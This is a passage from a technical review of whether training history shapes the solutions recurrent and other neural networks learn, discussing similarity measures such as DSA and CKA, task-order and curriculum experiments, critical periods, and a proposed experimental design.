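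Dynamical systems theory has an exact definition of sameness, called topological conjugacy. Let *f* take each state of one network to its next state, and let *g* do so for the other. The networks are conjugate if there is a continuous, reversible relabelling of states *h* such that

$$h(f(\mathbf{x})) = g(h(\mathbf{x}))$$

for every state **x**. Taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step.

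The definition requires two networks to match closely in structure but allows them to differ in speed. For example, a memory that keeps half of its value at each step is conjugate to one that keeps nine tenths, because raising the size of the first value to the power 0.152 turns halving into multiplying by 0.9. After ten steps, however, the first retains about 0.1% of what it stored and the second about 35%, so an experimenter studying memory would be unlikely to call them the same solution.

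Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) aims at conjugacy but needs only recorded activity. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, describe the steps. The researcher first joins each moment's activity to copies from earlier moments, because a nonlinear system can behave almost linearly in a large enough space of this kind. A regression then finds the matrix that best predicts the next moment from the present one. With *A<sub>X</sub>* and *A<sub>Y</sub>* as the matrices for the two networks, the distance is

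$$d(A_X, A_Y) = \min_{C}\,\lVert A_X - C A_Y C^{-1}\rVert_F$$

where *C* again ranges over rotations and reflections. This resembles Procrustes distance, except that it aligns two rules of motion instead of two sets of positions.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 flip-flop networks of various designs. Procrustes distance grouped the networks by design, as in the study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. But DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier using them could barely predict the design.

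Ostrow and colleagues also tested the opposite case, using three small systems that make a perceptual decision. One has two attractors, one has a line attractor, and one has a single fixed point to which activity decays. They chose inputs that made the average trajectories of all three indistinguishable. Procrustes distance on these averages could not separate the systems, but DSA on noisy single trials separated them almost perfectly. Kepple and colleagues' state-space measures could have missed this kind of difference.

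Noise makes the separation possible because a random push persists along the line attractor, fades in the leaky system, and grows near the midpoint between two attractors. *Disentangling recurrent neural dynamics with stochastic representational geometry* (2024) reports that geometric measures designed for noisy responses can, like DSA, compare noisy dynamics. Part of the failure of Procrustes distance therefore came from averaging across trials.

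### Where dynamical similarity analysis fails

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that two networks can have a small DSA distance but perform different computations, or a large distance but perform the same one. DSA aligns matrices using only rotations and reflections, but relabelling a network's states can change the measurements by a matrix that is neither, so DSA can miss a true match. It can also report a false match when a rotation aligns two matrices but doesn't correspond to any relabelling of states.

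To show that DSA misses matches, Godara and colleagues took ten versions of the logistic map, a one-variable equation whose behaviour ranges from a single fixed point to chaos. They smoothly distorted the variable to give each version an exactly conjugate counterpart. The distortion changed the DSA distances between versions, while the distances from their own method, which searches only over relabellings, were largely preserved. However, they gave their method a family of relabellings that included the right one. Nobody has such a family for a network of 100 units, so for now their criticism of DSA is more useful than their proposed replacement.

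It also assumes that conjugacy is the right standard. For the two leaky memories, applying the DSA formula directly to the rates 0.5 and 0.9 gives a distance of 0.4. This nonzero distance is an error if the aim is to detect conjugacy, but desirable if the aim is to compare memories.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues note another weakness of DSA: it does not consider how inputs affect the dynamics. This matters for the dots task because a network can solve it by changing its inputs with the context. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) extends DSA by separating a system's intrinsic dynamics from the effects of its input and comparing each part.

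DSA also has settings that vary between studies. Ostrow and colleagues used 75 delayed copies for the flip-flop networks and 100 for the decision systems, while *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) uses 33, spaced six steps apart. DSA distances from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

### Novel inputs and targeted perturbations

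All of these scores usually come from trials like those in training, where differences between networks are hard to detect. The networks have been trained to give the same answers on these trials, and some of their activity has to be similar to produce those answers. In Qian and Pehlevan's angle-memory task, for example, the activity of networks trained with the similarity penalty still predicted part of the activity of standard networks. When Qian and Pehlevan removed the activity that drives the output, none of the remaining activity was predictable.

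Trained trials also visit only a small part of state space, and two rules can match there but differ everywhere else. A new input moves activity into regions where training did not force them to match. Turner and colleagues found that some of their interval-reproduction networks responded a second time when another pulse arrived after the first response. A principal-component plot of trained trials could not reveal this. In delayed discrimination, a network that stored the first pulse in limit cycles gave correct, steady answers within the trained range, but its output began to oscillate at larger pulses and longer delays.

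A good probe is an input to which the candidate solutions would give different answers. Bowler and colleagues' unfamiliar odours may not meet this condition. Very extreme inputs are poor probes because two networks that perform the same computation can fail differently once their units saturate. In the interval-discrimination task, Turner and colleagues found it hard to relate the networks' behaviour on new inputs to their trajectories.

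Perturbing a network's activity in a targeted way can distinguish solutions that no ordinary input can. Suppose two networks make the same choices on every trial, and both ignore colour in the motion context, one by turning its selection vector and the other by weakening the colour input. An experimenter then pushes each network's activity along the direction in which colour input normally moves it. The push fades in the network that turns its selection vector. The other network weakens colour at the input connections, which the push bypasses, so it adds the push to its running total and its choices shift. This test identifies the mechanism, whereas a similarity score could at best indicate that the networks differ.

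The experimenter also has to choose what to perturb. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for double dissociations, in which disrupting one part of a network impairs one computation but spares another, and disrupting a second part does the reverse. In recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks, analysis of single units had found no clustered structure with certain activation functions, but the same networks showed strong double dissociations between subspaces, which are sets of directions in state space that involve many units. Silencing units one at a time could therefore wrongly suggest that two networks have no separate parts to compare.

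Like extreme inputs, a large perturbation can put a network in a state it would never reach by itself, where its response is little evidence of how it performs the task. Small perturbations that keep activity within the range seen on normal trials are easier to interpret. They are simple to apply to an artificial network but much harder to apply to an animal, where the experimenter records only some of the neurons.

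### A baseline from repeated seeds

Whichever measure researchers choose, they need to compare the differences between training histories with the differences between seeds before claiming that training history matters. Shuffling the stimuli can't replace this comparison, because it shows only whether two networks are more alike than unrelated ones.

The amount of variation found between trained networks depends on both the measure and the task. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) observe that common similarity scores give conflicting results even on whether networks that differ only in their random initialisation have similar representations. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), repeated training runs led to a range of solutions, and only some of the networks stored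 information in the phase of an oscillation.

On the running-total task, Qian and Pehlevan found that the DSA distance between their penalised networks and the 40 standard ones was much larger than the variation among the standard ones.

The digit classifiers of Bertram and colleagues show why a study should report the baseline for every measure it uses. CKA did not separate the specialised networks from the ordinary ones. On a measure of how the units' response profiles are arranged, however, similarity was 0.958 among ordinary networks and 0.502 between ordinary and specialised networks.

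## Whether differences survive matched performance and identical later training

A convincing test of path dependence needs networks with equal scores, identical training at the end, and a baseline from repeated runs. The networks in the shaping studies did not have equal scores. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, September 2026), a single-author preprint, comes closer to meeting all three requirements, but it studies small image classifiers rather than recurrent networks.

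### Reversing the order of two tasks

The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. Task A contained the digits 0 to 4 and task B contained 5 to 9. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights. One trained on A and then B, and the other on B and then A, with ten passes through the data for each task. Both then trained on C, a balanced set of all ten digits, with the same images in the same order and the same learning rate and number of updates. Mutlu also cleared the optimizer's momentum before C, so the earlier tasks could affect this phase only through the weights.

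A pair counted as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The measure of internal difference was

$$H = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CKA}_1 + \mathrm{CKA}_2}{2}$$

where the two CKA scores compare the networks' last two hidden layers. *H* is 0 if the geometry is the same in both.

Of the 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 updates on C. When they matched, their mean *H* was 0.139 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.153), and answers differed within pairs on 3.06% of images. Selecting the matched pairs did not create these differences, because all 20 pairs together had a mean *H* of 0.153 after 10,000 updates, and answers differed within pairs on 2.74% of images.

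That is a lot of disagreement for networks this accurate. Two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one is wrong. The average error rates at 10,000 updates were 1.40% and 1.52%, so disagreement could not have exceeded their sum, 2.92%. If the disagreement and error rates were measured on the same test images, paired networks almost never made the same mistake.

Mutlu then ran five pairs for 50,000 updates, or about 128 passes through C. Mean *H* was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. By the end, the two networks in a pair differed in accuracy by 0.18 points on average and disagreed on 2.93% of images. The rise in *H* is uncertain with only five pairs (p = 0.06), and Mutlu claims only that the difference did not fade.

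Tasks A and B had different labels, so half the outputs had no examples for ten passes, and the effect might have depended on this. Mutlu tested this by using upright digits as A and digits rotated by 90° as B, so that both tasks had all ten labels. All five pairs matched, with a mean *H* of 0.162 and 3.17% disagreement.

Another control tested whether one training history had left the network with less information about the digits. Mutlu froze the networks and trained new linear readouts on their last hidden layer. With 500 labelled images per digit, the readouts differed by 0.09 points on average, and a statistical test placed the difference within half a point. With 50 images per digit, the networks trained on A first did 0.58 points better (p = 0.027). The paired networks therefore held much the same information in a different arrangement. A mean CKA of 0.86 is compatible with a mild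 difference, such as one feature being encoded more weakly.

The last experiment changed the activation function. The standard ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so a unit whose summed input is negative for every image receives no gradient and may never recover. LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by 0.01, which lets such a unit keep learning. After 50,000 updates, mean *H* was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with LeakyReLU, and *H* was lower with LeakyReLU in all five pairs. Silent units may therefore help preserve the effect of history. However, accuracy within pairs differed by an average of 0.58 points with ReLU and 0.13 with LeakyReLU, so some of the gap in *H* may come from unequal performance.

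### The missing baseline

Mutlu did not compare pairs of networks that learned the tasks in the same order but differed in the order of images or in their starting weights. Two networks that both trained on A and then B, with the images shuffled differently, would also end with *H* above 0. If their *H* were 0.03, the order of tasks would matter a great deal, but if it were 0.14, reversing the tasks would have had no more effect than reshuffling the images.

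*What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) reports a motion-forecasting experiment with all 24 orders of four tasks. The choice of first task had a large effect on error, mainly because starting with the smallest task led to higher error. The order of the remaining tasks had an effect comparable to the variation between training runs.

Two networks can keep drifting apart after they have learned a task, because many changes to the weights barely affect the loss. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) demonstrates this with recurrent networks trained on the three-bit flip-flop. Moving a trained network's weights in directions that barely affect the loss eventually made it about as different from the original as an independently trained network. A continuous surface with eight regions replaced its eight fixed points.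 Mutlu's rise from 0.153 to 0.190 might be drift of this kind, which would also separate networks with the same history, so the long-run comparison needs a baseline too.

The result with 50 labelled images per digit is less affected by this problem, because random variation between runs should not consistently favour networks that trained on A first. Averaged over five random starts for the readout, their advantage was 0.50 points, and they did better in 15 of the 20 pairs (p = 0.011). The advantage is small, and in the main analysis it was significant for only one of four amounts of labelled data. But it is better evidence than *H* that task order itself had a lasting effect.

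### Studies that control for chance

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on German for 8,400 updates and then switched them to French. They also trained models only on French for the same total number of updates, a baseline that Mutlu lacks. The switched models predicted French text from audio almost as accurately as the French-only models (93.6% against 93.7%). The switched models' accuracy on German had fallen to the level of guessing without the audio.

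Plantinga and colleagues used RSA to compare how the models arranged 500 German recordings. The upper reference was the similarity between two models trained on the same language from different seeds, and the lower reference was the similarity between a German model and a French one. The models switched from German to French ended almost as similar to French-only models as French-only models were to one another, so by this standard early training on German made little difference. But the switched models remained slightly more similar to German models than French-only models were, by 8.3% on average (95% interval 2.9% to 13.7%). This excess levelled off after about 15,000 updates on French and was concentrated in the lowest four of the model's twelve encoder layers.

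The trace also affected later learning. The switched models relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than French-only models needed, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had started with English. Plantinga and colleagues kept the learning rate from falling late in training, so the trace did not survive simply because the weights had stopped changing. However, they tested for the trace with German recordings, so the result shows that the models kept something from an earlier task, but not that they recognised French differently.

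In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained image classifiers that learned the same first task, then different second tasks, then the same third task with identical images. Using separate runs, they identified the directions in which activity changed most during each second task. During the third task, a network's activity changed more along the directions from its own second task than along those from the other second task. This held for all four network designs on both image sets, with six test pairs in each case.

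The directions came from separate runs, so chance differences between two networks are a poor explanation. But Deng and colleagues measured how activity was changing, not which solution it reached, and they did not require the networks to have equal scores.

The effects of different training histories can also appear only on a new task. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small language models to track a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. This phase used as little as 1% of the training data. After further training on billions of words and word fragments of ordinary text, the models predicted text about as well as models that had skipped the stack phase. But after identical fine-tuning, the stack-trained models scored up to 3.9 points higher out of 100 on questions that require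 several dependent steps.

The same stack training gave no average benefit on these questions when it came after the ordinary text. In a smaller model with matched amounts of each kind of training, stack training after text lowered final accuracy on a synthetic four-step task below that of a model trained on text alone. But these models scored differently after the shared fine-tuning, and Shinnick and colleagues did not examine what had changed inside them. The result is therefore strong evidence that order affects what a model can learn next, but weaker evidence that order produces different solutions to a task that both models perform equally well.

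### Critical periods and warm starts

Earlier research on the lasting effects of training history mostly measured scores. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers on blurred pictures before training them for 160 passes on clear ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as without blur. Turning the pictures upside down at first did no lasting harm. Replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them, perhaps because the network learns from blurred pictures that fine detail is absent.

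Achille and colleagues also estimated how much the output depended on the weights in each layer. Networks trained on blurred pictures depended most on the top layer. If training switched to clear pictures early, the middle layers became more important, but if it switched late, the balance hardly changed. The networks switched late therefore differed in internal organisation, but they also performed worse, so this does not establish that training history can determine which of several equally good solutions a network learns.

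Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that early training can do lasting harm even when the early data are good. A network trained on half of an image set and then on all of it fitted the training images as well as one trained on the full set from the start, but it was less accurate on new images (74.4% against 78.0% in one comparison). The same procedure did not significantly harm logistic regression, a simpler model whose loss has a single minimum. This fits the idea that training history matters only when training can end in more than one place.

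Some choices of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but the final weights of those networks correlated little with the weights left by the first round, and training took about as long as starting afresh. These networks recovered their performance by losing most of the effects of the first round. Ash and Adams proposed shrinking every weight towards zero and adding a little noise before the second round, which takes less computation.

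*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) shows that critical periods do not require nonlinear units and depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data. Silent ReLU units therefore cannot fully explain lasting effects of early training. This agrees with Mutlu's finding that LeakyReLU reduced the difference without removing it.

In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reproduced both effects, then restored the learning rate to its initial value when the full, clear data arrived. This eliminated the warm-start gap and greatly reduced the damage from degraded pictures. Much of the apparent permanence therefore came from a learning rate that had fallen too low for the network to recover. Other remedies are less dependable. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), partly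 resetting the weights worked well in a large image network but helped only marginally in smaller ones.

One of Pawlak's experiments comes closer to showing a difference in solution. When only some classes had degraded pictures early in training, the final network often mistook other objects for members of those classes, even when its overall accuracy was high. Networks with similar overall accuracy can thus make systematically different errors, which matching them on average accuracy alone would not reveal.

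Long training on changing tasks can also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning from new data. *FIRE* (2026) lists several signs of it, including inactive units, growing weights and activity that occupies fewer dimensions. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) notes that growing weights can also make training numerically unstable.

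Loss of plasticity could also explain apparent effects of a curriculum. A pretrained network might keep an old solution because it has become bad at learning anything new, regardless of what it was trained on earlier. Pretraining on an unrelated task for the same number of updates would help to distinguish this from an effect of the curriculum's content. The problem may be smaller for easy-to-hard training, since *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds less plasticity loss when tasks change gradually than when they change abruptly.

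### Common final training in recurrent networks

Task order can also affect recurrent networks. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks performed worse across a series of four tasks when similar tasks followed one another than when the order alternated. That comparison measures performance scores, but *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes an experiment that comes much closer to testing path dependence.

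Some networks first learned the flip-flop task, while others first learned to integrate a stimulus and make a decision. Both groups then learned to reproduce the output of the same "teacher" network in response to random input. Each phase lasted 30,000 epochs.

These are low-rank networks, which means that a few vectors determine the whole matrix of recurrent connections. In the simplest case,

$$W_r = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{m}\mathbf{n}^{\mathsf{T}}$$

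where *N* is the number of units. If the network is also linear, its output depends on dot products such as **n**·**m**, which sets how strongly activity feeds back on itself. Other dot products, such as **m**·**m**, have no effect on the output. Doubling **m** and halving **n** makes **m**·**m** four times as large but leaves every connection unchanged.

After training on the shared task, networks with different histories had converged to the same values for the dot products that affect the loss, but they still differed in the dot products that do not affect it, which the task did not constrain.

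This favours the view that the task determines the solution, at least for the computation that produces the output. The learning rate in the shared phase was ten times lower than at the start of the earlier phase, which should have helped old differences survive. But copying a teacher's response to random input leaves little freedom in how the output behaves. Larger differences may last in a laboratory task that requires an answer only at the end of a trial.

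### A decisive experiment

The following design would test all three views in recurrent networks. The numbers are proposals, and researchers should fix them before training begins.

1. **Choose two tasks that leave different amounts of freedom.** One is the context-dependent running total. Standard training always produced line attractors in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, although oscillating solutions exist. The other is delayed discrimination, where seeds alone can lead to slow points or limit cycles. The trial structure must stay fixed, because *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) shows that adding a period after the response can replace point attractors with limit cycles.

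2. **Prepare six groups with equal numbers of early updates.** One group trains on the full task throughout. Another learns to hold a value steadily, which should favour fixed or slow points, and another learns to produce a rhythm, which should favour limit cycles. Two groups learn both skills in opposite orders. The last learns an unrelated task, as a control for loss of plasticity.

3. **Repeat each history.** Use 50 sets of starting weights in every group, and train each one twice with different random orders of early trials. Repeat everything at a second scale of starting weights, to compare the effect of history with that of a network setting. This requires 2,400 networks for the two tasks, fewer than Huang, Singh and colleagues trained. With 50 networks per group, a change from 18 limit cycles to 32 would give a *p*-value of about 0.01.

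4. **Give every network the same final phase.** It should use the same trials in the same order, with the same loss and learning rate, and the optimizer should start afresh. No term from an earlier task should remain in the loss. A sample of networks should repeat this phase with a higher learning rate, since Pawlak's results suggest that a low one can preserve old differences. Another sample should receive the final trials in a new order, to measure drift.

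5. **Match performance and keep training.** Two networks match if their accuracy on new trials differs by at most 0.5 percentage points, both overall and for each type of trial, and their losses differ by at most 5%. Training then continues for ten times as long as it took to reach this point. Researchers should report how many networks in each group never match, because leaving them out could hide an effect of history on failure.

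6. **Compare the solutions in several ways.** Extending the delay will show whether activity rests or cycles. Graphs of the trajectories can sort the networks into types, while DSA and CKA measure distances between them. Small pushes to the activity then test whether the apparent mechanism really produces the answer. For every distance, the researchers calculate Δ, the average between histories minus the average within them.

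| View | When scores first match | After the long shared phase |
|---|---|---|
| History selects the solution | Rhythm training leads mostly to cycles and holding a value mostly to slow points; Δ is clearly above zero | The groups still differ, and Δ remains above zero |
| The task selects the solution | Groups may still differ | Groups reach the same type of solution, and Δ falls towards zero |
| Chance and settings matter more | Every group has a similar mixture of types; Δ is close to zero | The mixture remains, and the scale of the starting weights changes it more than history does |

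If distances grow within every group while Δ stays near zero, the networks are drifting, and we can't infer anything about their histories from a lasting difference between two of them. The answer could also depend on the task. If rhythm training produces lasting cycles in delayed discrimination but not in the running total, training history can affect which solution a network learns only when the task has more than one.

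## Why early training could constrain what is learned later

Training two networks on the same final phase can show that differences from their earlier training persist, but not why. Researchers have proposed that early training may weaken features of the input that the target task needs, build components that later training reuses, or make rewarded behaviour easier to find. Later tasks may also overwrite what a network learned from earlier ones. Some of these mechanisms can lead networks with different histories to different solutions, while others only make one network learn more slowly than another, a difference that enough further training would remove.

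### Features that early training suppresses

A network that has learned to ignore a feature responds in much the same way whatever the feature's value, so its activity varies along fewer directions in state space, which researchers call compression. If the target task depends on that feature, the network has to start distinguishing the feature's values again.

The two-weight network *y* = *abx*, which illustrated rich and lazy learning, also shows how long that takes. The feature *x* affects the output with strength *u* = *ab*. Suppose the task requires a strength of *s* and the feature has a variance of 1. The loss is then ½(*s* − *u*)², and gradient descent in small steps changes the weights at the rates

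$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-u), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(s-u)$$

By the product rule, *u* changes at the rate (*a*² + *b*²)(*s* − *u*). If the weights are balanced, meaning that *a* and *b* are equal, then *a*² + *b*² is 2*u*, and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

The rate depends on the feature's present strength as well as on the remaining error, so a weak feature grows slowly even when the error is large. Solving the equation gives the time it takes to grow from *u*₀ to *u*₁:

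$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{u_1(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u_1)}$$

With *s* = 1, a strength of 0.01 takes about 3.4 units of time to reach 0.9, and a strength of 0.0001 takes about 5.7. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit is 100 updates, so these times are about 340 and 570 updates. Suppressing a feature a hundredfold therefore delays learning but doesn't prevent it. Learning stops short of the right answer only when both weights are exactly zero, and a little noise would move them off that point.

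Suppression is also slow. While a feature is irrelevant, *s* is 0 and *u* falls at the rate 2*u*², so going from 1 to 0.01 takes 49.5 time units, about fifteen times as long as the recovery. A penalty on large weights would speed up the decline, but the network could still recover the feature if it were useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

Nonlinear units can make the delay much longer or even permanent. The gradient through a tanh unit is proportional to the slope of tanh, which is only about 0.00018 at an input of 5, so learning is thousands of times slower there than at an input near zero. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input stops learning. Nonlinear networks can also have local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere.

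### Learning exceptions to a rule

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, tested the idea of compression on people and feedforward networks. They asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs had every combination of two types of wings, two types of antennae and two body patterns. One feature predicted the correct label for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions.

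Everyone had 240 training trials in five blocks of 48, with feedback after each answer. Sixty of the trials showed exceptions. Only the order of the trials differed. Each person was then tested on 16 trials without feedback, and Rubruck and colleagues worked out which strategy best explained the answers.

They also trained one network per person on exactly the trials that person had seen. Each network had 32 ReLU units, very small starting weights and noise in its hidden activity.

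| Order | Exceptions in each block | People using rule and exceptions | People using rule only | Networks using rule and exceptions | Networks using rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| Constant mix | 12 in every block | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Complex to simple | 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

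Rubruck and colleagues chose the learning rate and noise level that best reproduced the human learning curves, which makes the match between people and networks less surprising. But the advantage of simple-to-complex training on exceptions did not depend on that choice, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations they tried.

Both people and networks began with the simple rule. People trained on a constant mix got only 44% of exceptions right in the first block, which is below chance and suggests that they were applying the rule to the exceptions. After 48 trials, the networks' hidden activity separated the bugs almost entirely along the direction that carried the rule. By the end of training, the two exceptions were further apart in networks with simple-to-complex training than in those with a constant mix, while separation along the rule direction was about the same.

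Rubruck and colleagues summarise this with the participation ratio, the measure of effective dimension that Kepple and colleagues also used. The ratio was slightly higher after simple-to-complex training (2.37) than with a constant mix (2.27). Across all the networks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on exceptions. The correlation does not establish which caused which, since a network has to separate the exceptions from the other bugs to answer correctly.

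Reaction times are indirect evidence of which features people attend to. Someone who attends only to the rule feature should answer exceptions as quickly as other bugs. In the third block, where all three groups saw the same proportion of exceptions, the simple-to-complex group took 14.7% longer on exceptions than on other bugs, compared with 7.8% longer for the group that had a constant mix throughout.

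The two-weight equation applies to this task only by analogy. Whether a bug is an exception depends on a combination of two features, neither of which predicts the label by itself, so a linear network could never learn the exceptions.

### The effect of one shared block

In the last block, exceptions made up half the trials for the simple-to-complex group, a quarter for the constant-mix group and none for the complex-to-simple group. Some of the difference between the groups at test may therefore reflect what people and networks had practised most recently.

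Rubruck and colleagues checked this in the networks by adding a sixth block, which contained 36 ordinary trials and 12 exceptions for every network. The disadvantage of complex-to-simple training disappeared. The advantage of simple-to-complex training on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points but remained clearly above zero.

This is a small version of common final training, and the result is compatible with a delay. If each further block removed the same share of the advantage, less than half a percentage point would remain after five more blocks. One extra block is too few to show whether the decline would continue at that rate, level off or stop. Rubruck and colleagues did not give people a shared final block, so recent practice could have had a larger effect on the human result.

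### Pretraining on a simple or a complex rule

If a curriculum works by undoing compression, learners who start with more compressed representations should gain more from it. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first trained for 270 trials on bugs of another colour. For some, one feature determined the label. For others, the label was an exclusive-or of two features, so attending to only one of them was not enough. Everyone then learned the task with exceptions, either in the simple-to-complex order or with a constant mix.

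In matching networks, the participation ratio after pretraining was 1.09 for the one-feature rule and 2.93 for the exclusive-or. The simple-to-complex order later improved accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points in networks pretrained on the one-feature rule and by 1.8 points in those pretrained on the exclusive-or.

People showed a similar pattern. After the one-feature rule, the order raised the share of people who used both the rule and the exceptions in the last block from 41.7% to 78.8%. After the exclusive-or, the share rose from 51.4% to 73.4%, a significantly smaller gain (p = 0.012). People whose reaction times suggested closer attention to the single relevant feature late in pretraining also gained more from the order (p = 0.015).

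The comparison between the two kinds of pretraining is more informative about path dependence. The group pretrained on the one-feature rule did worse than the exclusive-or group when later trials came in a constant mix, but slightly better when they went from simple to complex. Pretraining had no significant overall effect on test accuracy. A suitable order of later trials was enough to overcome any disadvantage left by the simple rule. Because the experiment had no group without pretraining, it cannot distinguish between harm from the simple rule and a benefit from exclusive-or pretraining.

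Rubruck and colleagues repeated the experiment in networks with the hidden layer frozen at its starting values, so that only the readout learned. Pretraining could no longer compress the hidden activity, and the participation ratio was 3.36 in both groups. The simple-to-complex order now helped both groups about equally, by 11.1 points after pretraining on the one-feature rule and 11.3 after the exclusive-or. They conclude that the effect of pretraining requires a change in the representation.

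The control supports that conclusion, although its starting weights were also a hundred times larger, which puts a network in the lazy regime even without freezing. But the frozen networks had no compression to undo and still gained more from the curriculum than the ordinary ones, which is a problem for the broader claim that curricula work by undoing compression. Part of their gain may come from recent practice, since Rubruck and colleagues ran the shared final block only on the networks from the first experiment. Compression is therefore a better explanation for why some learners gain more than others than for why the order helps at all.

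### Components that later training reuses

Early training can also leave a network with useful components. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for such components in the dynamics of recurrent networks. They use "dynamical motif" to mean a pattern of activity around a set of fixed points that carries out one computation, such as storing a direction.

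In one task used by Driscoll and colleagues, the network receives a direction, holds it in memory and then responds in that direction. A network trained only on this task stored the direction on a ring of fixed points. During the delay, the ring lay at right angles to the output weights, so the memory had no effect on the output. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring tilted, and the stored direction could then affect the output. Driscoll and colleagues changed the input gradually from its delay value to its response value and found a ring at every step, which is good evidence that the network used the same structure for memory and response.

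They then trained a network on this task together with another that required a response in the opposite direction. The task cue shifted an unstable fixed point, which sent activity towards a different stable point in each task. Both tasks then used the same ring. Networks nearly ten times as large also shared fixed points between tasks, even without noise, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. In networks with only positive unit activity, trained on 15 tasks, silencing a cluster of units impaired the tasks that relied on that cluster's motif and spared others.

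These networks learned their tasks together, so the sharing does not by itself show that order matters. The transfer experiment comes closer to showing this. According to The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, a news report on the study, networks with relevant pretraining reused their motifs on a related new task. Networks without it had difficulty and reached variable outcomes, though some modified their motifs after extended training. Driscoll told the magazine that the order in which an animal learns tasks should affect its speed and strategy, and that she planned to test this in mice.

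The part of that prediction about speed has better support than the other part. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) used rewards to train networks of 256 units to choose between goods. As in the cortex, 80% of the units could only excite others and 20% could only inhibit them. In the standard task, two goods differed in quantity. In the risky task, they also differed in probability, so the network had to combine quantity and probability.

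Battista and colleagues trained networks on harder tasks after no preparation, after the standard task, or after the standard task and then the risky one. The harder tasks were choices among three goods, between bundles of goods, and between goods shown one after the other. They trained ten networks for each combination, and each added stage of preparation reduced the number of trials needed to learn the harder task.

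That count leaves out the trials spent on preparation, and the experiment had no group with irrelevant pretraining. Battista and colleagues argue that the additional experience is what they meant to study. This is reasonable if the question is whether prior learning helps, but a control like the one Hocker and colleagues ran would show whether the content of that learning mattered. Battista and colleagues also did not compare the three groups' final solutions.

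Other results from the same study suggest that such a comparison should look at the networks' attitude to risk rather than their basic circuit. Twenty networks trained on all five tasks from different starting weights developed the same circuit, in which units favouring one choice excited inhibitory units that suppressed its rival, so training history would probably change it little. But some networks treated a 25% chance as if it were about 33%, and others as if it were about 19%. Battista and colleagues attribute these differences to random starting weights and the order of trials. Networks that first learned the standard task, where every outcome is certain, might be consistently biased in one direction.

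### When reuse leaves a lasting difference

A second feature in the two-weight model shows when reuse can do more than save time. Suppose two features always agree, so either is enough to solve the target task. Their strengths are *u*₁ and *u*₂, each with its own balanced pair of weights. The error now depends on the sum of the strengths, and each changes at the rate

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = 2u_i(s - u_1 - u_2)$$

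Both strengths always grow or shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio never changes. If early training left them at 0.5 and 0.001 and the target is 1, they end at about 0.998 and 0.002. A network with the opposite history ends with the values reversed. Both networks answer every trial of the task perfectly, so no error remains and further training changes nothing. They would respond differently to a new input in which the two features disagree.

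This is path dependence in the strict sense, but it requires the features to be equally good. Suppose the first carries noise with 1% of the variance of the signal, while the second is exact. A network that relies on the first still has a small error, which slowly strengthens the second. Starting from a strength of 0.001, the second feature takes about 350 units of time to reach 0.5, compared with about 3.5 without the first feature. The earlier training then only delays the learning of the second feature, but an experimenter would have to train a hundred times longer to see this.

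The components of recurrent networks are far more complicated than single features, but the same reasoning suggests when reuse should affect the final solution. If training on the target task alone would produce the early component anyway, as seems true of the ring that stores a direction, reuse speeds up learning without changing the solution. But when several different components would work, the final phase of training is unlikely to replace the one the network already has. Bowler and colleagues' limit cycle, which survived training on the full task almost intact, may be an example.

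### Making rewarded behaviour easier to find

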